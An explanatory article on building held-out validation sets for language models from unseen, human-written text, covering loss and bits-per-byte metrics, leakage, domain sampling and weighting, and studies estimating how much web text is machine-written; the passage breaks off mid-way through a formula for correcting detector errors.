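# Building held-out validation sets for language models from unseen, human-written text

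## What a held-out validation set measures and how it can mislead

A held-out validation set is text that developers keep out of a language model's training data so they can measure how well the model predicts writing it was not trained on. The result is one number for the whole set, or one for each kind of text in it. Developers use these numbers to choose training data, compare model designs and forecast from small models how well a large one will perform. They can trust the numbers only if the text was absent from the training data and was written by people. Both conditions are hard to meet, because the training data may include trillions of words from the same web that supplies the validation text, and because language models now write some of the text on the web.

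### Prediction and the division of the data

Language models process text as tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word breaks into several. A program called a tokenizer splits the text using a vocabulary fixed before training, commonly with 50,000 to 150,000 entries. At each position in a text, the model uses the tokens so far to give every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next in the training data.

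A model's score on its training text overstates how well it predicts new text, because training fitted the parameters to that text. A validation set is text kept out of training and used to score the model without updating its parameters. Many projects also keep a separate test set. Developers who try fifty variants and keep the one with the best validation score have slightly fitted their choice to the validation set, so they save the test set for a final measurement that plays no part in their choices. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, includes a research task with all three sets. The task's training pool is raw web text in nine languages, including spam and cookie notices. Its validation and test sets are filtered web text, with about 750,000 tokens per language in each, and no document in either set is a near-duplicate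 of one in the pool or in the other set.

### Loss, perplexity, bits per byte and compression rate

The basic score is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of token $x_t$ given all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91, and the loss is 2.30 nats per token. Confident mistakes are expensive: a token to which the model gave one chance in a million adds 13.8 nats to the total.

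Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = e^{L}.$$

In the example it is 10. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Both scores depend on the tokenizer. A tokenizer with longer tokens leaves the model fewer predictions to make, each of them harder, so two models with different tokenizers can differ in loss per token and still predict the text equally well. The remedy is to divide the total by a length that no tokenizer can change, namely the number of bytes $B$ in the text. (In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte.) This gives bits per byte:

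$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{T}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}.$$

Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts nats to bits. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), who introduced the 825 GiB training corpus *The Pile*, recommended bits per byte over bits per character because what counts as a character in Unicode is ambiguous. Some later work still uses bits per character, and the two measures are nearly equal on plain English text.

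Bits per byte also has a concrete meaning. A method called arithmetic coding can turn a model's next-token probabilities into a losslessly compressed file, and the ideal length of that file in bits is the model's total loss in bits. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, accordingly define bits per byte as the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text. An uncompressed byte takes eight bits, so Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, report the same quantity as a percentage, the compression rate:

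$$\mathrm{CR} = 100\cdot\frac{\mathrm{BPB}}{8}.$$

A compression rate of 10% means the ideal encoding is a tenth of the original size, not counting the storage needed for the model.

A model with a loss of 2.0 nats per token has a perplexity of 7.4. If the text averages 4.5 bytes per token, dividing 2.0 by 0.693 gives 2.885 bits per token, dividing that by 4.5 gives 0.641 bits per byte, and dividing again by 8 gives a compression rate of 8.0%. The last two figures depend heavily on the number of bytes per token. Gao and colleagues measured 0.29335 tokens per byte for GPT-2's tokenizer on the Pile, or about 3.4 bytes per token. At that ratio, the same loss is 0.846 bits per byte, about a third worse.

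Tan and colleagues scored 80 models on a dataset of newly published text from July 2026. Averaged over fourteen categories, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 6.00% and a half-billion-parameter Falcon model scored 9.88%. The gap between some of Gemma's own category scores was wider, with 3.16% on C++ code and a worse 9.17% on English fiction. A validation score therefore depends on what the set contains as well as on the model, and scores from different sets can't be compared.

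### What developers decide from the score

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company used validation loss to develop Beam, an open-weight model announced in October 2026. Its developers tested every proposed change to the pretraining recipe, data mixture or numerical format on a "ladder" of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. For each result, they estimated how much computation the unchanged recipe would have needed to reach the same validation loss. Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a small error in the loss causes a large error in this estimate. They adopted a change if it reliably saved computation across model sizes without harming stability or results on other evaluations. Reflection used the same procedure to compare classifiers that grade web pages for quality. On general web validation text, training data ranked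 by its own classifier was on average 1.35 times as compute-efficient as data ranked by a widely used open classifier.

Choosing a data mixture by hand would take a training run for every combination of web text, code, books and so on. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes how developers avoid this by training small models on a limited number of mixtures, recording the validation loss in each domain (a part of the corpus with its own kind of language), and fitting a function that predicts the loss from the mixture. One such function takes the exponential of a weighted sum of the domain proportions. Developers then search the fitted function for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. Newer methods also include the scale of training in the function, because the best mixture changes with scale. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025)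 compares two mixtures of English and Chinese, one 85% English and the other 50%. One mixture looked better in small-scale comparisons, but the fitted curves showed the other doing better at larger scales.

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to forecast model scores. They trained about 1,000 models, fitted a formula for the score as a function of model size and amount of data, and used it to predict the score of a 25.1-billion-parameter model, well outside the fitted range. The prediction was off by 0.47%. The average error over all their extrapolation targets was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the older formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla work. Forecasts this accurate are useful only if the validation set itself is not off by several per cent.

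Models are sometimes judged only by their score on a held-out set. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes an open contest to get the lowest held-out loss on a fixed set of web text. Participants had ten minutes on eight H100 processors to train a model, which had to fit into 16 MB together with its training code. The contest received more than 2,000 submissions.

### Running text and question benchmarks

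A question benchmark counts how many questions a model answers correctly, judged against reference answers. A validation set of running text measures how well the model predicts each token. This suits base models, which have been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. A base model can fail a question because it mishandles the format, and Tan and colleagues give this as a reason to score plain text instead. Running text also yields more measurements, since a thousand-token article gives a thousand results and a multiple-choice question gives one. However, many of those tokens test spelling, grammar and layout, and the score doesn't measure whether the model can answer anything correctly.

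Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.884 across their 80 models between compression rate on technical text and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of 14,042 questions. (The sign is negative because a lower compression rate is better.) Some of that correlation must come from size alone, since larger models tend to do better at both. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) offers more direct evidence of a link between validation scores and benchmark scores. Models trained on repeated data and models trained on paraphrased data fell on a single curve relating validation bits per byte to downstream performance, and the paper concluded that validation loss was enough to predict capability, whatever the training settings.

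*Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) found an exception. When text in the target language was scarce, adding a second language to the training data lowered validation loss as much as having two to three times more unique target text. It raised benchmark accuracy as much as having two to thirteen times more, and the gap between the two estimates grew with model size. Validation loss seems to be a good guide for comparing recipes that differ in how often they repeat or rephrase the same material, but a poorer one when a recipe adds a different kind of material.

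### Leakage and machine-written text

Leakage occurs when the training data contains validation text, either exactly or in a close variant. Suppose a validation set includes a regional newspaper's page that reprints a news agency's report, and the training data includes the same report from thirty other sites. After a sentence or so, the model can continue from memory, and its loss on the rest drops close to zero. If such pages make up 5% of the set's bytes, and the model's loss on them is 0.10 bits per byte instead of 0.641, the overall loss falls from 0.641 to 0.614. The model appears to have improved by 4%, although it is no better at predicting unseen text. This apparent improvement is roughly eight times the average error of the forecasts by Li and colleagues.

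If validation text leaks equally into every model's training data, the models' ranking might not change. But developers often use the score to compare training datasets, which differ in the documents they contain. If one candidate dataset contains the agency report and the other does not, the leak makes the first look better.

Entirely new text can still give misleading results if a language model wrote it. A model generates text by picking tokens to which it gives high probability, so it predicts its own output unusually well. The same tends to be true of close relatives that share its training data or learned from its output. For example, if a model from family A drafted a travel guide published last week, a newer model from family A will probably get a lower loss on it than an equally capable model from family B, because the guide contains phrasing typical of family A. With enough such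 text, the validation set ranks models by their resemblance to whichever model wrote the most of it.

Human text that a model has translated, rewritten or cleaned up carries the same risk. The loss is computed on each token, and the wording of a machine-translated forum post comes from the model even though the ideas are the human author's. Li and colleagues prohibit "model-generated or model-processed content" to keep the set from favouring particular model families. They state this as a principle, not as a measured effect.

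### Why random selection prevents neither failure

The simplest way to get a validation set is to hold back a random sample of the corpus. Gao and colleagues did this with the Pile, drawing 0.1% of the data uniformly at random for validation and another 0.1% for testing. Each set still came to more than 1 GiB. This method keeps the sampled documents out of training, but copies of them can still end up there because they are separate entries in the corpus. If a page appears twice and one copy is drawn for validation, the other has about a 99.8% chance of going into training. Gao and colleagues removed duplicates before sampling but still warned that some might be split between the sets.

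Validation text taken from a separate file of the same corpus can still overlap with the training data. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used a different portion of a web corpus for validation, and no web address appeared in both portions. But 45 validation documents, about 0.8%, had an exact copy in the training data, mostly boilerplate pages under other addresses. The authors thought this was too few to justify a search for near-duplicates, so the number of inexact copies is unknown. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (2026) drew 10,240 candidate documents and rejected 1,433 of them, 14%, because the training data contained the same source document or a full copy of its text. The researchers add that near-duplicates and shorter shared passages may have survived the check.

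Random sampling does not keep machine-written text out of a validation set, because the sample has roughly the same make-up as the pool it is drawn from. If a model wrote one in ten pages of the corpus, a model also wrote about one in ten pages of the validation set, and a larger sample only tends to bring that share closer to one in ten.

When one developer holds text out of its training data, other developers may still train on it. *Byte Language Models* (2026) evaluates its models on a validation set from the training of OLMo 3, an open model. The set contains 18,523 documents from well-known collections such as C4, the Pile and WikiText-103. It is suitable for models whose training data excludes those documents, but other developers could have downloaded the collections and trained on them.

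### What the set has to be

Li and colleagues set out four principles for a validation set, and *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) had applied nearly the same list to program code a month earlier. With a rule against repetition, there are five requirements:

1. The text is unseen. Neither the documents nor copies or close variants of them are in the training data of any model under comparison.
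2. People wrote it, and no model has since changed the wording.
3. It is varied. Scores differ so much between fiction and code that a narrow set measures one skill and hides the rest.
4. It is of good quality. Broken sentences, scanning errors and leftover menus are hard to predict for reasons that have little to do with a model's ability, and they add noise to the score.
5. It does not repeat itself. A page that occurs twenty times in the set counts twenty times in the average and adds no new information.

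Choosing text that a model has not seen can make a validation set less representative. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) used 6.3 million tokens from a company's closed-source codebase, written by experienced engineers for production use, and checked them for exact and near-duplicates against the training data. Private code is very unlikely to have appeared in the training data, but it reflects one company's languages and conventions, and the authors acknowledge that no single source represents all code. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* addressed the same problem by adding a second set from public code, which is more varied but more likely to have been seen in training.

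Li and colleagues built a set of 30 million English tokens in three equal parts: web pages found by searching Google for the subjects of Wikipedia articles, newly published textbooks, and papers posted on the preprint server arXiv after 2024. They sorted the text into 55 domains, dropped short or defective documents, and kept those that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated highest. The recent books and papers address the first requirement, and the range of domains addresses the third. It is less clear that the set meets the second, because the steps they list include no check for machine writing, though many authors were already drafting with language models by 2024, and the final selection relied on one model's ratings.

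Reflection describes Beam's validation sets in one sentence, as varied collections of code and web text that it put together itself. It does not give their sources, sizes or dates, or mention screening for machine-written text. It did decontaminate all of its training data by deleting any document that contained a substantial part of a validation sample. This addressed leakage into Beam, but Reflection could not do the same for the other companies' base models that it scored on the same sets. If some of those models had trained on the same pages, their losses would be too low, and Beam, which matched or beat the comparable ones, would look worse beside them than it should.

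## Choosing the domains and sampling them evenly

Before collecting any text, developers have to decide what the score should represent. If they will use the score to choose training data for a general-purpose model, the validation set needs to include every kind of text on which that choice could make the model better or worse. An experiment with a narrower purpose can use fewer kinds of text. For example, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), a study of how models overfit to repeated data, trained separate models on web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia and code, and scored each one on held-out text of the same kind.

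Leaving out a domain can hide a large difference between models. Gao and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text from different corpora. One model trained on the Pile, which mixes web pages with papers, books and code, and another on CC-100, a filtered web corpus. On held-out web pages, the Pile model scored 0.999 bits per byte (lower is better) and the CC-100 model 1.087, a gap of 9%. The scores were 0.795 and 1.816 on arXiv papers, and 0.560 and 1.651 on code. A validation set of web pages alone would have made CC-100 look only slightly worse. The comparison favours the Pile, because its model had trained on the same collections that supplied the test text. But a third model, trained on unfiltered web pages, also beat the CC-100 model on papers (1.264) and code (0.930). Gao and colleagues suspected that the cause was CC-100's filter, which had removed pages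 that differed too much from Wikipedia.

### Marking the domains

To sample by domain, developers need a domain label on every document. The easiest labels to get come from metadata, the information stored with a text, such as its web address, subject code, forum or file extension. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, used metadata to divide English text and code into 546 domains, and their sources show the errors in each kind of label.

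Dividing the web by site produces too many domains. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) counted about 18,500 sites with more than a thousand documents each, and 14.7 million with fewer, in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers can keep only the largest sites, as Magnusson and colleagues did with the hundred sites that have the most pages in C4, a corpus built from Common Crawl. But a large site may contain almost any kind of text, and those hundred include Medium, YouTube and Google Sites.

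Subject codes have the opposite problem, since one text can have several. *M2D2* (Reid, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) takes 145 domains from Wikipedia's categories and arXiv's subject codes. Wikipedia's page on biotechnology belongs under both biology and engineering, and *M2D2* leaves such pages out of its evaluation sets. A subject code also doesn't show how a text is written. When Reid and colleagues adapted a model to one domain and tested it on others, the collection a text came from often predicted the result better than its subject did. An encyclopedia article on topology and a research paper on topology should therefore have different labels.

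People choose where to post on a forum, so the labels come from those who know the community. The errors in forum data come from how someone prepared it. In the Reddit data that Magnusson and colleagues used, each post is a separate document and comments shorter than 500 characters are missing, so a model has to predict long posts without seeing what they answer. File extensions are reliable labels but describe only a file's format, so the hundred "programming languages" in Paloma include plain text, Markdown and circuit-board designs alongside Java and Python.

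Where metadata is missing or too coarse, a classifier can supply the labels. Wettig and colleagues labeled each web page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. They drafted the categories by hand, had a large model (Llama 3.1 405B) label sample pages, and revised the categories after reviewing its answers. Then they trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to reproduce the large model's labels and ran it over the whole 200-billion-token corpus. Topic and format were nearly independent, scoring about 0.10 on a scale of shared information from 0 to 1.

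A classifier like this inherits the mistakes of the model it imitates. The large model had difficulty distinguishing comment sections from discussion forums, so Wettig and colleagues merged the two. Each page also gets a single topic and a single format, even if it fits several. Automatic clustering groups pages by similarity and needs no predefined categories, but the clusters shared much more information with topic (0.46) than with format (0.13), so a sample balanced across clusters could still contain very little of some formats.

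Developers should fix each domain's share before they filter for quality, because filtering changes the mix. Wettig and colleagues found that two popular filters favoured different topics and formats. To combine a filter with a fixed mix, they first set the number of tokens for each domain and then took the highest-rated documents from each one. The same order works for a validation set.

### Paloma's sources and samples

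Magnusson and colleagues drew their 546 domains from 16 sources, meaning existing datasets or parts of them.

| Purpose | Sources | Domains | Tokens, validation and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard corpora and benchmarks | C4, mC4-en, WikiText-103, Penn Treebank, RedPajama, Falcon RefinedWeb, Dolma | 18 | 14.1 million |
| Fine-grained domains | M2D2 papers, M2D2 Wikipedia articles, large websites in C4, Reddit forums, programming languages | 515 | 102.1 million |
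| Differences between dialects | TwitterAAE | 2 | 1.4 million |
| Fringe communities | Manosphere, Gab, 4chan | 11 | 6.0 million |

They used stratified sampling, drawing a set amount of text from each domain. Within a domain, they picked documents at random until they reached a target number of tokens. The target was usually 100,000 tokens per domain in each of the validation and test sets, and 1 million for a source with no marked domains. They chose these targets after measuring how much perplexity varied between samples of different sizes. A few sources did not contain enough text to reach the target.

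A uniform random sample, like the Pile's own validation set, reproduces the proportions of the corpus. Emails from the energy company Enron make up 0.14% of the Pile, and filtered web pages make up 18%. A uniform sample of 100 MB would contain about 18 MB of web pages and 0.14 MB of email, which is about eighty messages. A stratified sample of the same size would contain about 4.5 MB from each of the Pile's 22 components.

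The choice of domains still depends on judgement and on the labels available. The Allen Institute for AI's *Dataset Card for Paloma* acknowledges that no one group of researchers can prescribe a complete list of domains, and that different research goals call for different ones. Paloma also counts some overlapping domains as distinct, such as academic papers, which appear in several of its sources.

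### How six models ranked across the domains

To test the effect of training data, Magnusson and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens each. The models had the same design and tokenizer but different training corpora, from which the researchers first removed documents that overlapped with Paloma. Three of the corpora (C4, mC4-en and Falcon RefinedWeb) came only from Common Crawl. The other three (the Pile, RedPajama and Dolma) also included sources such as books, papers and code.

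The models' ranking changed from domain to domain. The RedPajama and Pile models stayed about the same distance apart across the hundred Reddit forums, but the gaps for the three web-only models were irregular. The Pile model's gaps were also irregular on scientific papers and programming languages, where it did far better than the median in some domains but not in others. As training went from about 20 billion to 150 billion tokens, the C4 model got worse on 65 domains and the mC4-en model on 43.

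The most extreme result came from academic text. The C4 model's perplexity was 391,171 on the arXiv papers in RedPajama but 14 on the academic papers in Dolma, an overlapping domain. Giving each of the tokenizer's roughly 50,000 entries the same probability would produce a perplexity of about 50,000, so the model did much worse on the arXiv papers than uniform guessing. It gave tiny probabilities to the actual next tokens and much higher ones to other tokens.

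The papers' subjects can't explain this. RedPajama's arXiv text contains a lot of LaTeX, the markup authors use for formulas and layout, while Dolma's papers were processed differently. C4's creators had used rules to remove text that was not natural language. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that a single set of cleaning rules may have removed some kinds of text completely, so the model never trained on them. They did not test this by changing the rules, but similar failures elsewhere fit the explanation. On files from Max, a programming language for music, the RefinedWeb model's perplexity reached 21,652 and the mC4-en model's reached 1,409. Because a score on "academic papers" may mostly measure familiarity with LaTeX, a domain label should record how the text was processed as well as what it is about.

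Magnusson and colleagues also compared each source's ranking of the six models with the rankings from eight question benchmarks. No source's ranking correlated well with all eight. For HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage, the rank correlation was −0.77 with C4 and 0.94 with RedPajama, so the rankings from those two sources must have been largely opposite.

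They warned against reading too much into these correlations. The benchmarks ranked the six models inconsistently, and a benchmark's rankings at one saved stage of training had an average correlation of only 0.513 with its rankings at the next. The strongest correlations could also be due to chance. With six models, a rank correlation of 0.83 or more in either direction comes up by luck about 6% of the time, so about seven of the 128 correlations would be expected to be that strong, and five were. The clearer link that Tan and colleagues found between compression and MMLU came from 80 models ranging from 0.1 billion to 36 billion parameters, while these six were all the same size.

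Loss can also be a poor measure of a particular ability. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), which took most of its held-out sets from Paloma, found that its models' training loss correlated only slightly with how well they handled long contexts.

### Which domains move together

If two domains always ranked models the same way, a validation set would need only one of them. Larger models tend to predict everything better, so almost any two domains look interchangeable when judged by raw scores. Across the 80 models in Tan and colleagues' study, the correlation between scores on each pair of five text types was between 0.803 and 0.969.

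Tan and colleagues therefore adjusted for each model's overall score. For each text type, they used the overall scores to predict the models' scores and kept the residuals, the amounts by which models did better or worse than predicted. The residuals for scientific papers and code had a correlation of 0.838, those for news and English fiction 0.812, and those for code and news −0.015. A model that does better on code than its overall score predicts will probably also do better than predicted on scientific papers, but its code result gives no indication of whether it will do so on news.

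According to the paper's text, the residuals control for each model's overall score, but according to a figure caption, they control for the logarithm of its number of parameters. The caption is probably right. Residuals from a fit to the overall average have to nearly cancel out across the text types, so one type's residuals can't correlate positively with those of every other type. Yet the residuals for encyclopedia articles did, at 0.315 to 0.550. If the caption is right, the finding compares models with others of their size. The practical advice stays the same, because a validation set with only one of code and news would still miss a difference that the other would show.

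### Weighting by size and weighting equally

To combine domain scores into one number, developers have to give each domain a weight. Let $s_d$ be the bits per byte on domain $d$, $B_d$ its size in bytes, $B$ the size of the whole set and $D$ the number of domains. The two usual choices are

$$S_{\text{size}} = \sum_{d} \frac{B_d}{B}\, s_d \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_{\text{equal}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} s_d.$$

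Whether a change appears to help can depend on how the domains are weighted. Suppose web text is 90% of a set and legal text 10%, and a new data mixture makes the model slightly better on web text and worse on legal text. The average loss over the whole set can fall even though the average that weights both domains equally rises.

| | Share of bytes | Old mixture | New mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
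| Web text | 90% | 0.800 | 0.792 |
| Legal text | 10% | 0.600 | 0.630 |
| Weighted by size | | 0.780 | 0.776 |
| Weighted equally | | 0.700 | 0.711 |

The size-weighted score improves by 0.5%, and the equal-weighted score worsens by 1.6%. The size-weighted score measures how well the model predicts text in the proportions of the set. It suits a developer who expects those proportions in use, but gains in a large domain can mask losses in a small one. Equal weighting makes those losses visible, but it can also lead a developer to reject a change that helps nearly all of the text.

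A stratified sample leaves both options open. Magnusson and colleagues show how to recover the score for any other mix from the losses already measured, by weighting each domain's loss $L_d$ by its share $\alpha_d$ of the tokens in that mix:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(\sum_d \alpha_d L_d\Big).$$

For bits per byte, each domain's share should be measured in bytes. This is harder with a uniform sample, because small domains may contain too little text for a reliable loss.

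Developers should average losses or bits per byte before converting them to perplexity. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 14 on six domains and 391,171 on a seventh. The mean of the seven perplexities is 55,894, which comes almost entirely from the seventh domain. Averaging the losses and then taking the exponential gives 60.

Under equal weighting, the weight each source gets also depends on how finely its text is divided. Of Paloma's 546 domains, 167 are fields and subfields of academic papers from one source, so an equal average gives that source 31% of the weight. Tan and colleagues weight by bytes within each of their 14 categories and then weight the categories equally. Ten of the 14 are scientific papers or code, the two types whose residuals are positively correlated.

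The way domains are grouped can change how models rank. On the 14-category average, Qwen3.5-9B beats Llama 3.1 8B, with a compression rate of 6.59% to Llama's 6.79%. When the same published scores are averaged within each of the five text types and then across the types, Llama leads by 7.57% to 7.66%. Llama is better on news, fiction and encyclopedia articles, and Qwen is better on papers and code. Neither average is the correct one, so developers should choose the grouping before they see any scores and publish the result for every domain.

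### Dialects and languages

TwitterAAE, Paloma's source for dialects, contains one set of tweets in African American English and another in what its creators call White-aligned English. A statistical model assigned the labels using location data and census figures, so they are partly guesses based on where people live. The International Corpus of English involves less guesswork because local research teams collected it in places such as India, Jamaica, Kenya and Singapore. Magnusson and colleagues left it out of the published benchmark because access restrictions prevented them from redistributing it.

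Even a separate score for a dialect can hide weaknesses. Magnusson and colleagues compared the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, an open model. The larger model had lower perplexity in every domain, but the smaller one was better on average at predicting 32.1% of the vocabulary entries in the tweets and 8.5% in text from large websites. These differences barely affect perplexity because common words dominate it. In the website text, about 5% of the entries accounted for half of the total loss.

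For languages other than English, comparing scores can't show which language a model has learned best. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on a family of models for Indian languages, gives held-out loss for each script. Hindi had a higher loss than some languages with much less training data, which the report attributes mainly to harder test text. The units also distort the comparison. Tokenizers split some scripts into more pieces than others, which affects loss per token, and a character in Hindi's script takes three bytes in UTF-8, which lowers bits per byte. Comparing two models in bits per byte on the same Hindi text avoids these problems.

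Skill in English predicts skill in other languages poorly. Tan and colleagues found that a curve based on model size explained 93% of the variation in scores on English encyclopedia articles but only 59% on non-English ones. They balanced the non-English sample so that no single language would dominate, but they report one score for all of them. A developer who cares about particular languages needs a separate domain for each. The labels for rare languages also need a human check, since Gao and colleagues found automatic language identification too unreliable to support conclusions about those languages.

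### Offensive sources

Magnusson and colleagues included three sources with high levels of hate speech: posts from the social network Gab, a politics board on 4chan, and a group of masculinist forums. Perplexity on these sources is meant to show how much exposure a model has had to such writing, and a low score is not a goal. They left these sources out of their combined score.

The scores were hard to interpret because they closely followed document length. Gab's short posts had high perplexity, while the long threads from 4chan and the forums gave the models more context and had lower perplexity. Formatting also matters, because Paloma includes details such as timestamps in the text of some social media posts, and the model has to predict them. It is therefore safer to compare two models on the same source than to compare scores across sources.

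Using word lists to remove offensive text from a validation set also removes harmless text. Gao and colleagues found that a profanity checker flagged the German article "die" every time. The mC4-en model, one of the six, got worse on a domain about dating and sexuality as it trained, and Magnusson and colleagues suggest this happened because content filters had blocked terms common in such discussions. A validation set cleaned with the same filters would probably not have revealed the problem.

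### Domains made of a few long books

Domains with equal numbers of tokens can have very different numbers of documents. In the Pile, the average Wikipedia article is 1.11 KiB, so it takes about 300 articles to reach 100,000 tokens. The average book in its largest book collection is 538 KiB, so a single book would exceed that target. Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that they have only dozens of documents for some domains, especially books. The score for such a domain depends heavily on which authors were drawn, and one leaked book could distort it.

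The remedy is to set a minimum number of documents as well as a token target, and to take an excerpt from each long document. Tan and colleagues used 500 samples in every category and cut each to at most 3,584 tokens under eight tokenizers. Short excerpts can't show whether a model uses text from many pages earlier, so the team ran a separate test on scientific papers, using up to 32 KiB of each.

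## Finding text that is both new to the model and written by people

People wrote nearly all the text on the public web before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but current models have probably trained on much of it. Text published after a model's training cutoff, the date its developers stopped collecting training data, is probably new to that model, but another model may have written it. Collectors can meet both conditions with old writing that nobody has put online, or with new writing that they can confirm people wrote.

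There is good evidence that people wrote the older text on the web, but it has gaps. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector that estimates from patterns in the wording whether a model wrote a text, on 20,100 web pages archived before 2022. It flagged two. The detector may have missed some model-written pages. When Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, it missed the output of davinci-002 and babbage-002, two models of the older kind that could only continue a text. Few people were publishing such output before 2022, so this probably affects few pages. However, machine translation was already common, and a machine-translated page fails the second condition, that the text be written by people.

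### How much new web text is machine-written

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (August 2026), Pew Research Center drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 pages in all. It ran the text through Open Pangram, a free detector that scores a page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-written), and flagged every page that scored 0.2 or more. It flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 sample.

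A snapshot contains pages of every age, so the detector flags a higher share of new pages than of the whole snapshot. Between 10% and 15% of pages carried a publication date in their code. Among the July 2026 pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the detector flagged 35%. This is consistent with the 10% flagged among all sampled pages if about a quarter of those pages were published after ChatGPT's release and the detector flagged 1% of the rest. But Pew Research Center warns that dated pages are not a random subset of the web, so the 35% may not hold for new pages in general.

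Rates differed widely by type of site. In January 2026 the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages, 1.0% of .edu pages and 0.8% of .gov pages. The .gov figure is about five of 669 pages.

Some flagged pages are false positives, written by people. Open Pangram flagged around 1% of .com pages in 2021 and 2022, when almost none were machine-written. The researchers also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram 3.3, a commercial version, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them, but two detectors that rarely flag anything will agree on most pages by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. If both detectors flagged about the same number of pages, they agreed on a little under half of the pages that either one flagged. The estimated share of machine-written pages can still be about right, since false positives and misses partly cancel,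 but someone building a validation set has to decide on individual pages.

The wording of the web has also changed. Between January 2023 and January 2026, em dashes became about twice as frequent, commas before the last item of a list became 63% more frequent, and constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled, though they are still rare. Words typical of model output, such as "delve" and "testament", more than doubled. Two-thirds of that last rise had happened by July 2023, when Open Pangram flagged under 3% of .com pages as machine-written, so machine writing can hardly account for all of it. A change in which pages Common Crawl collected may explain part.

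Dolezal and colleagues looked only at new pages. They sampled pages from the Internet Archive by month of first capture, from August 2022 to May 2025, and took the oldest copy of each. They kept English text and scored each page's longest paragraph if it had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, Pangram v3 classified about 35% of the pages as machine-generated or machine-assisted. The month of first capture only approximates the publication date. A page from 2015 that the archive first captured in 2025 counts as new, which would make the estimate too low.

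The highest figure comes from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026). The digital marketing agency took 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026. It ran each through three commercial detectors and averaged their estimates of the share that was mostly machine-written. That share was 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. It has stayed near 50% since early 2025 and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

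Graphite also tested the detectors, which wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of 15,700 articles published before ChatGPT as AI-generated. They missed, on average, 0.1% to 2.0% of 6,000 articles that Graphite had generated with three recent models. Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had then edited, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, a news report on the findings, points out that many writers now use AI for part of their work, such as outlining or rewriting.

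### Why the estimates differ

Visokay and colleagues ran the largest study, which covered 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimated that a model had written or edited text on about 24% of pages across all languages and 32.8% of English-only pages.

| Study | Pages counted | What counts as machine-written | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Detector score of 0.2 or more | 10% |
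| Pew Research Center | The same, dated after ChatGPT's release | Detector score of 0.2 or more | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived by mid-2025 | Machine-generated or machine-assisted | about 35% |
| Graphite | English articles from early 2026 | Mostly machine-written | 49.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages of any age, August 2026 | Machine-generated or machine-edited, corrected for detector errors | 32.8% |

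Most of the differences come from what each study counted. Articles and listicles are easy to generate and bring in search traffic, so a sample of only these should contain more machine writing than one that also includes shop pages and club notices. The age of the pages also matters. Graphite's plateau concerns newly published articles, and even if the machine-written share of those stays flat, the share across the whole web can keep rising as new pages are added to older ones. Visokay and colleagues found the overall share growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the two years before.

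The gap between 10% and 32.8% is harder to explain, because both figures describe English pages of any age, from the same archive and almost the same month, and both rely mainly on Open Pangram. One difference is that Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's errors. Suppose the detector flags a share $s$ of machine-written pages and a share $f$ of human ones. If the true share of machine-written pages is $p$, the share that it flags is

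$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

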